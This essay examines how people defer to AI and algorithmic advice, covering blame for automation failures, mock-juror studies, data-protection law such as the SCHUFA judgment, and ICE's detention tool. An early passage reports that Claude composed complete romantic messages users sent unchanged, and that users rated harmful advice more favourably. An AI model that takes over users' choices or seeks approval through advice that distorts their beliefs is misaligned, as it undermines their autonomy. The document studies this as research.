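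Sharma and colleagues usually could not see what users valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for such harm rather than the harm itself. Among the severe ratings, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even so, a service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of these. Potential for harm was more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

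Some users clearly followed the advice. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages and told them when to send them. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They may have rated the advice before they saw its results, or they may like being told what to do. Either way, an agency that chose a chatbot based on staff satisfaction could pick one that serves its staff badly.

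Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, the share with at least moderate potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

The low rate doesn't measure how often people defer to language models, because Sharma and colleagues separate deference from disempowerment. A person can follow advice and still see the facts clearly and act on her own values. If a benefits officer asked a chatbot about every claim and adopted every answer, and the answers were accurate and fit her values, she would add nothing to the count of harmful conversations, although the chatbot might be determining all her decisions. Officials also ask different questions than people seeking relationship advice do, and they may use workplace systems that a sample of consumer chats doesn't include.

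The definition also considers only the user, while an official's decisions mostly affect other people. Fox wanted grounds for ending grants, ChatGPT gave him some, and he stood by them under oath. By this definition, he may not have been disempowered. The scholars who lost their funding took no part in the conversation, so a study of the conversation's effect on the user would have missed them.

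## Who is blamed when followed advice turns out wrong?

When a decision turns out badly, people usually blame whoever signed it, even if software largely determined it. Officials and doctors know this, so one who expects more blame for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it has a reason to follow advice she doubts. The system can then have power over her even if she doesn't trust it and has plenty of time to check its advice.

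### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the operator is blamed, others go on thinking the technology is sound and pay less attention to its designers and managers.

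The idea grew out of the history of aircraft autopilots. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) found that the focus on human responsibility persisted even as automation took over more human tasks. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes badly, only the pilot can be formally at fault.

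The first accident Elish discusses is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and drained water from the core. Backup pipes didn't help because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically.

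The operators controlled the pumps, but designers had decided what the operators could see. Managers had let the blockages continue for weeks and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved money. News reports still mainly blamed human error. The president's commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, although it also found systemic problems at the plant.

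In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them stalled the plane by raising the nose when he should have lowered it. Another tried to correct this, but the controls didn't show either man what the other was doing. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed, so the plane's advice discouraged the correct move.

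All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the crew's responses, the crew's training and the plane's feedback among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed no dose delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have noticed the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

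### The Uber test car

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, says the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to intervene. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The car never alerted her, according to a law-journal post, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

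The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and declined to charge Uber, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

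The systems in these accidents both gave advice and acted. The Uber car drove itself, so Vasquez had seconds to stop it. When software only advises, nothing happens until people act on its advice, so they usually have more control than Vasquez had and a weaker excuse. But they may depend just as heavily on what the designers chose to show them, and their part in the decision is still the easiest to see. Unlike Vasquez, they can also be blamed either for following the advice or for rejecting it.

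### Four outcomes

The table shows what a person can expect when she follows or overrides advice that turns out to be right or wrong, assuming every mistake causes visible harm.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She followed it** | No harm, no blame | Harm, but she can point to the advice |
| **She overrode it** | Harm, and the file shows that she rejected a correct warning | No harm, and little credit |

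Let F be the blame she expects for following wrong advice and V the blame she expects for overriding right advice. If she thinks the advice has a probability q of being wrong, she can expect less blame from following it when

q × F < (1 − q) × V, or equivalently q < V ÷ (F + V).

Suppose a doctor or judge wants to minimize the blame she can expect. If following wrong advice and overriding right advice bring equal blame, she should follow the advice whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure the advice is wrong. If she is 70% sure, she can expect 0.7 units of blame for following it and 0.9 for overriding it. Following is then safer for her, though probably not for the patient or defendant.

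Most people also care about the harm itself. If either mistake would trouble her conscience as much as four more units of blame, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for following the advice and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 for overriding it. She overrides it, and her threshold for overriding drops to about 58%. Blame therefore has the most influence on people who care little about the outcome or never see it.

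### How mock jurors judge doctors

The argument depends on whether people blame someone more harshly for wrongly overriding advice than for following wrong advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer after an AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. After exclusions, 1,356 participants remained, and their average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the doctor gave.

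| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose therefore scored 1.9 points lower, having lost both advantages. Rejecting advice to give the unusual dose lowered the rating by only about half a point, because the doctor lost the AI's support but gained the advantage of giving the standard dose.

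Legal scholars had expected the standard of care to matter more than agreement with the AI. Courts compare doctors with normal practice, so a legal analysis quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* calls AI safest for liability as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions that doctors would have made anyway. Mock jurors judged doctors more favorably for providing standard care, but agreeing with the AI helped doctors more.

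A replication gives the table weaker support. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same scenario, run in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. Physicians were included because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. All three groups rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it. When the advice was unusual, they rated accepting and rejecting it as about equally reasonable, so a doctor who distrusts an unusual recommendation seems to gain little by following it.

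The American results confirm the earlier pattern, as Tacconelli and colleagues say, but the effect was much smaller. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, and the AI's support made a difference of only about 0.4 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the samples and question wording also differed.

Radiologists who miss an abnormality can be blamed slightly less if an AI also missed it, and considerably more if the AI found it. In an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in a case of bleeding in the brain, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

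The incentive to follow an AI warning may be even stronger than these figures suggest, because following a false alarm usually leads to extra tests rather than a missed disease. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the consequences of disagreeing are so serious that they discourage radiologists from doing so. The patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests that the radiologist may have thought unnecessary.

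When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, says this information also increased sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI. Telling jurors about error rates may therefore lower both F and V, and the incentive to follow the AI weakens only if V falls by a larger proportion than F.

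A hospital can also reduce the penalty by changing when the radiologist sees the AI's result. Penn State describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly rejected an AI's warning. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's case without AI, although the questions differed. The first reading takes extra time, but if the hospital records it, the record shows what the radiologist thought before she saw the advice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect her when the AI misses something.

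In all these experiments, individuals judged short written cases without the arguments between experts that a real jury would hear. The experiments tested how others judge doctors, but not whether fear of blame changes what doctors do. Some doctors expect to be blamed whatever they choose. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A doctor who expects equal blame for wrongly following advice and for wrongly rejecting it has no reason to follow advice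 she thinks is probably wrong.

### When blame favours overriding

A needless detention after a bail hearing stays hidden, but if a judge follows a recommendation to release a man and he commits a serious crime, the public can blame her by name. V is therefore close to zero for a recommendation to release. If V is 0.1 and F is 3, she minimises blame by following the recommendation only when she puts the chance of such a crime below about 3%. Her position is reversed when the recommendation is to detain, because releasing the man would mean overriding a warning.

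Fear of blame therefore pushes a judge towards detention whatever the algorithm recommends. A recommendation to release can weaken that pressure if it lets her share the blame with the legislature, which is how Albright explains the rise in lenient bail in Kentucky. But fear of blame can't explain everything judges do. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, although that kind of override is the most likely to get them blamed.

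The same asymmetry affects child-welfare screeners. If a screener closes a call and the child dies, a high score in the file will count against her. An unnecessary investigation distresses the family but rarely becomes news. She therefore has much more reason to follow a high score than a low one.

### Operators with real control and makers who pay

A person who takes the blame is a moral crumple zone only if she had little control, and some operators had a good deal of control. Vasquez could see the road and was free to brake, and the prosecutor told the judge that watching the road was her only job. In Vasquez's defence, research that Elish cites shows that people become less alert as automation does more of the work, and Uber should have planned for this. One can reasonably think that Vasquez and Uber were both at fault and still object that only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

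How much blame someone deserves for signing off on wrong advice depends on whether she had the time, information, competence and permission to refuse it. If she had all four and never looked at the case, she deserves much of the blame. Officials can also use software to escape blame they deserve. The government tried to do this in court when it attributed the sorting of humanities grants to ChatGPT.

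Courts sometimes make the manufacturer pay, too. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

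Tesla's Autopilot steers the car, so the verdict against Tesla is weak evidence of how a jury would treat the maker of software that only advises. Even in this case, the jury held the driver mostly responsible. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) relies on that finding to argue that the punitive award has no legal basis.

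The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that limit, Tesla would still owe about $170 million.

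## Does the law treat advice that is followed as a decision?

While courts and juries assign blame after something has gone wrong, data protection law restricts in advance which decisions an organisation may leave to software. Most of these rules apply only if no human makes the decision, so an organisation can try to avoid them by having someone sign off on the software's output. The right to an explanation or a human review also often applies only to automated decisions, so a person refused by a clerk who copied the software's answer may have fewer rights than a person refused by the software alone.

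*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces these rules to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The EU adopted a broader version in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view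 and contest the decision.

Europe's data protection authorities took the view in 2017 that a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a human takes some part in it. Rijo reports that their guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so a signature without meaningful review does not take a decision outside the article.

### The SCHUFA judgment

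SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores. It uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on these scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

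The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
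2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software had calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, and the CJEU considered that enough.

Because the first step treats the score as a decision, the bank's employee has no bearing on the second step. She acts only after that decision has been made. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the court would have had to ask how carefully she considered it. Instead, her conduct matters only to the third condition, which is more clearly met the less she adds to the score.

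The CJEU also feared a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and OQ could not demand that the company explain the logic behind the score. The bank could not explain it either, because a lender generally doesn't have that information. The court therefore held that calculating a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the court left German judges to check whether German law provided a valid one.

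"In almost all cases" describes how often banks follow low scores, which is weaker evidence of influence than Dahl's M. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores but would have refused 90% of them from their bank statements alone. The score then changes only seven in 100 of these decisions, although the bank seems to draw strongly on it. M would be much larger for a lender that knows little about its applicants beyond their scores.

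Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court's conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore be a decision if the bank that receives it applies a strict cutoff, but only information if the bank investigates further. SCHUFA would have to know how its customers use its scores to tell whether it is breaking the law.

### How later rulings apply it

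The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025, after a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month. According to Rijo, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or court. It cannot simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done with OQ.

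Austria has since applied the SCHUFA judgment directly. In September 2025, its data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's score for use in automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. But the authority accepted that the energy supplier using the score could rely on the exception for contracts. In another Austrian case, later heard on appeal by the supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), the lower court asked whether the score was decisive for the contract and found that it was a decisive factor in how the company dealt with the customer.

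A court can also answer this question in the agency's favour. Austria's public employment service piloted AMAS, a system that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. People in the lowest group could not get some of the expensive training. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, citing expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. In September 2025 a federal court annulled the ban, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

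The court distinguished AMAS from SCHUFA because the employment service's advisers had real authority. They interviewed every job seeker first, could see an explanation of each result, and were allowed or even obliged to depart from the result. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices tracked those corrections so managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the software's results. The court saw no sign that advisers would treat the results as decisive despite their instructions.

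These safeguards were better than those in Poland's job centres, but they mostly describe what advisers were supposed to do. Polish counsellors were also free to change a profile, but hardly ever did. Records from the Austrian pilot could have shown how often advisers departed from the score, but the service had to delete all its AMAS data, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The service has abandoned the project.

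Regulators have an easier task when no person approves a decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its software automatically suspended or removed drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. If Uber had paid someone to approve each suspension, the authority would have had to show that this person approved them without real review, which is much harder.

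### Meaningful involvement in Britain

British law had its own version of Article 22 until February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

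*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, explains what "meaningful" requires. A person must assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. They must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. These requirements are close to the conditions for a real review, but they do not include having enough time to do it.

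Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does entering the data. Excluding ordinary data entry is sensible, but the rule also excludes officials like the pretrial officer in Virginia who changed his answers to see whether the recommendation would change, which gave him more influence over the result than many people who sign one have.

The ICO looks mainly at what the reviewer does, so someone who studies every file and then always defers to the system could meet its standard. But according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. A high follow rate is a good reason to ask for evidence of that assessment.

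The current guidance is not final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that courts will have to take the ICO's code of practice into account, but that the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

The Act allows the government to weaken the test. Ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, whatever the staff do. The intelligence services already have a looser rule, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Cigna's doctors had such an opportunity when they signed denials in batches.

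### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that the EU's AI Act can regulate a system even if a human formally makes the final decision. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including many used to hire and manage staff, apply from 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing their output. It lists automation bias as a danger, particularly where a system makes recommendations and people decide.

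However, Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice, and an overseer who knows about the bias can still be subject to it. Article 6 comes closer to a test of influence. It exempts some systems from the high-risk duties if they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Developers make that assessment themselves before selling the system, so they have to predict how people will respond to it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

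### American tests

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to prison had mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's developer kept its method secret. The court ruled against him, but it required judges to give other reasons that independently support the sentence and required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings about the tool's limits.

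In practice, the "not determinative" rule mostly tests the reasons a judge writes down, though it sounds like a test of influence. A judge who deferred to a score can usually find something else in the file to support his sentence. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but a judge is as poorly placed to know this about himself as the clinicians who denied that AI had misled them.

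Colorado's AI Act of 2024 used a much broader test, covering important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, in which an AI system's output was a "substantial factor". An output met that test if it helped in making the decision and could alter the outcome, even without proof that it had done so. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026 while they debated rewriting the act, so this wording is better treated as an example of how to draft such a rule than as settled law.

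California's 2026 law on firing is narrower, aimed at dismissals that rest on AI alone. If courts take "alone" literally, a manager's signature would be enough to avoid it. Separate rules from the state's privacy regulator, which Rijo says apply to automated decisions from January 2027, are harder to avoid this way, because human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

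We can compare these tests by applying them to two people who approve a system's recommendations. One reads every file but nearly always defers to the system when she disagrees with it, and the other signs without reading the files.

| Test | What it examines | Reads, then gives way | Signs unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the user relies on the score | Probably applies | Applies |
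| Colorado, 2024 wording | Whether the output could alter the outcome | Applies | Applies |
| UK general rule | What the reviewer did and could do | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| California privacy rules | What the reviewer knew, analysed and could change | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| UK intelligence services | Whether a human had an opportunity to intervene | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

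Only the first two depend on the influence of the advice, and neither requires evidence of what would have happened without the advice. The UK's general rule and California's privacy rules depend on the quality of the human's work. The rule for the intelligence services depends only on form, as would California's firing law if read literally.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that even the stricter rules assume oversight that people are mostly unable to perform, because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice and struggle to tell the two apart. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. Requiring oversight therefore leaves much of the harm in place. It also makes a flawed tool easier to defend, since the agency can answer criticism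 by pointing to the human, who may then take the blame for the tool's mistakes.

Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. In the AMAS case, the Austrian court accepted training, instructions and monitoring as sufficient safeguards, whereas Green would have asked for a test of whether advisers notice wrong scores.

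Human reviewers are more useful on some tasks than a general rule against relying on them would suggest. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were better judges than the AI. But Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency whose staff do catch errors could show it.

A defender of human sign-off can reply that a named official is useful even if she rarely catches an error. Someone has to give reasons, hear appeals and answer to a court, as the government had to for ChatGPT's labels in the humanities grants case. An appeal can also bring in facts the first reviewer never had, such as an unusual reason for a medical test.

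This is a good argument for keeping someone answerable, but a weaker one for treating their signature as proof that a human decided. OQ's bank could name an employee who refused the loan, but that employee could not have explained the score. Under the GDPR and the British Act, people can use these rules to contest a decision only if it was automated, so a signature meant to protect them can remove that right if it counts as human involvement. Lawmakers could avoid this by granting the rights whenever a decision-maker uses automated advice. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this by entitling people to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain important decisions based on its output, even if a human made them.

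## Whose power is it when the advice is followed?

Dahl's M can show that advice changed an outcome, but not whose power that was. Some people attribute the power to the software, others to the organisation that built it, and others to the agency that gave it to the official.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues attribute the power to certain AI systems themselves. They count something as an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it and treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A system can meet this test even when people formally keep the final say. They compare such systems to companies, which the law has long treated as parties that can own property and make contracts. Markets fail the test because their results emerge from many people's separate choices, whereas people can trace an AI system's outputs to that system and contest them.

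The power arguably belongs to the AI's maker, which chose the data, the objective and the defaults. The designers of Virginia's sentencing tool, for example, made youth count against defendants by choosing to predict reoffending. The CJEU similarly held in SCHUFA that the company calculating a credit score could be the one making the decision.

The power arguably belongs to the deployer because it chose the tool, sets the cutoff and can stop using the tool. McMahon reasoned this way when she held that ChatGPT's labels for humanities grants were attributable to the government. This view also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, since they argue that a capable system has only as much power as people let it have.

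### Moving the cutoff

Suppose a tool scores 100 defendants and recommends detaining everyone with 14 points or more. Twelve people score that high, and another 20 score between 10 and 13. If the agency lowers the cutoff to 10, the tool recommends detaining 32 people instead of 12, even though no one's score or predicted behavior has changed.

How many people go to jail depends on how officials respond. If they detain 25% of the middle group without a recommendation to detain and 60% with one, the new cutoff sends seven more people to jail. Dahl's measure of power, M, is the difference between those two rates, 0.35, and that power belongs to whoever moved the cutoff.

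Choosing a cutoff also means judging how much detention is worth accepting to prevent misconduct. Suppose that 40% of people with a score of 14 would miss court or be arrested again if released, compared with 25% of people with a score of 10. An agency that detains people with 14 points locks up 2.5 people for each one who would have missed court or been arrested again. If it also detains people with 10 points, it locks up four of them for each one. Better data could make these percentages more precise but could not show which ratio is right.

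### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes its scoring rules, which Evans and Koulish obtained after four years and a lawsuit. The software scores each person separately on danger to the public and risk of absconding. It originally combined the scores into one of four results: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to explain any disagreement in writing.

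At first, the tool recommended release in only 0.6% of cases, between July 2012 and December 2013, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention 100%* (2018), and ICE officials frequently overrode even those recommendations. By February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of all the tool's recommendations, often to follow local policy. Some field offices refused bond to anyone with a drink-driving record.

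In January 2014 ICE headquarters changed the tool to suit its staff. The low band for public danger now ended at 3 points instead of 4, and the high band began at 9 instead of 12. Someone with two recent traffic offences had 4 points, so she moved from low to medium. If her risk of absconding was low, the tool used to recommend release but now left the decision to the supervisor. A supervisor who wanted to detain her no longer had to override a recommendation or give a reason.

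In a memo, headquarters said the changes would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making, and predicted fewer overrides. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had based the stricter scoring on those decisions rather than on evidence that people rated low risk had later committed crimes. But some changes were lenient, such as recommending release for people with a low danger score and a medium risk of absconding.

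Koulish and Calvo (2021), in *The Human Factor*, looked for the same pattern across several versions of the tool. The more unevenly officers had rejected low-risk and high-risk scores, the more punitive the next scoring update tended to be. The officers thus had some power over the tool. Anyone who counted overrides only after an update could mistake this for the tool's power over the officers, because the tool had already adapted to their decisions, making it a chameleon in Dahl's sense.

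In 2015, ICE rewrote the tool's scoring to match new immigration enforcement priorities that President Obama had announced. The tool now gave 14 points for risk of absconding to anyone who had entered illegally after 1 January 2014, but none for earlier entries. Nine points were enough to put a person in the high-risk band. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

The treatment of drink-driving shows how far the scores had moved away from predicting danger. The software counted a drink-driving charge as heavily as the most serious crimes when calculating whether to detain someone, but left out those extra points when calculating how secure the detention facility should be. If the extra points had measured danger, they would have belonged in both calculations.

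On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. An ICE spokesman confirmed this to Reuters, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, which summarises Reuters' 2018 investigation. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention 100%* reports that ICE said it wanted to align its processes with the president's executive order on immigration enforcement. The spokesman also said the tool could still make recommendations about bond. That is hard to reconcile with the rules Evans and Koulish obtained and with government data cited by The Intercept (2020), which both show that ICE dropped the bond option in 2015.

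### How officers responded

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the 2017 change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers rejected that recommendation only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

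Dahl's M for the change is about 0.05 across all cases. That is small in percentage points, but it means that half of the people who would have gone free did not. The figure reflects several changes at once, because ICE also altered the risk scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

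The software change probably explains only part of the rise in detention that year. Evans and Koulish cite Reuters' finding that the detention rate for people with no criminal history tripled. Hausman's figures imply that the change raised detention from about 90% to about 95% of all decisions. The effect may have been larger for people without a record, but other policies were also changing.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test gives different answers for officers and for headquarters. An officer could not easily get around the tool, especially with a supervisor ready to reverse her, but headquarters could rewrite the tool overnight. A recommendation given to nine in ten people also carries little information about any one of them, so an officer who followed it was mostly following the agency's policy. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release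 but almost none of the recommendations to detain, so they deferred most when the tool agreed with the agency's preference for detention.

Releases dropped suddenly when the software changed in June 2017, months after the president signed his order, so the change seems to have had an effect that the order alone did not. ICE might still have achieved the same result with a memo. Hausman cites research showing that New York police officers made fewer street stops when their department required more paperwork for them, without any algorithm. Changing the software also made the policy harder for outsiders to see, which is why Hausman suggests that agencies make such changes openly.

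All of this supports crediting the power to ICE. It doesn't show whether power should be credited more to a tool's makers or to its deployers, because ICE controlled both the design and the use of its tool.

### One model in many offices

The company that trains a language model is usually separate from the thousands of organisations that use it, and because those organisations share a model, their mistakes become correlated. Suppose a creditworthy woman applies to five banks, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If the banks judge independently, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five follow the same model and send it the same information, the chance is one in ten. Each bank is as accurate as before, but she can no longer get around a mistake by trying another bank.

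The same people are likely to lose each time. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) explain that statistical models trade accuracy in rare situations for good average performance. People whose circumstances are poorly represented in the training data are affected by more of the errors, and the model's output may not show that their cases are unusual.

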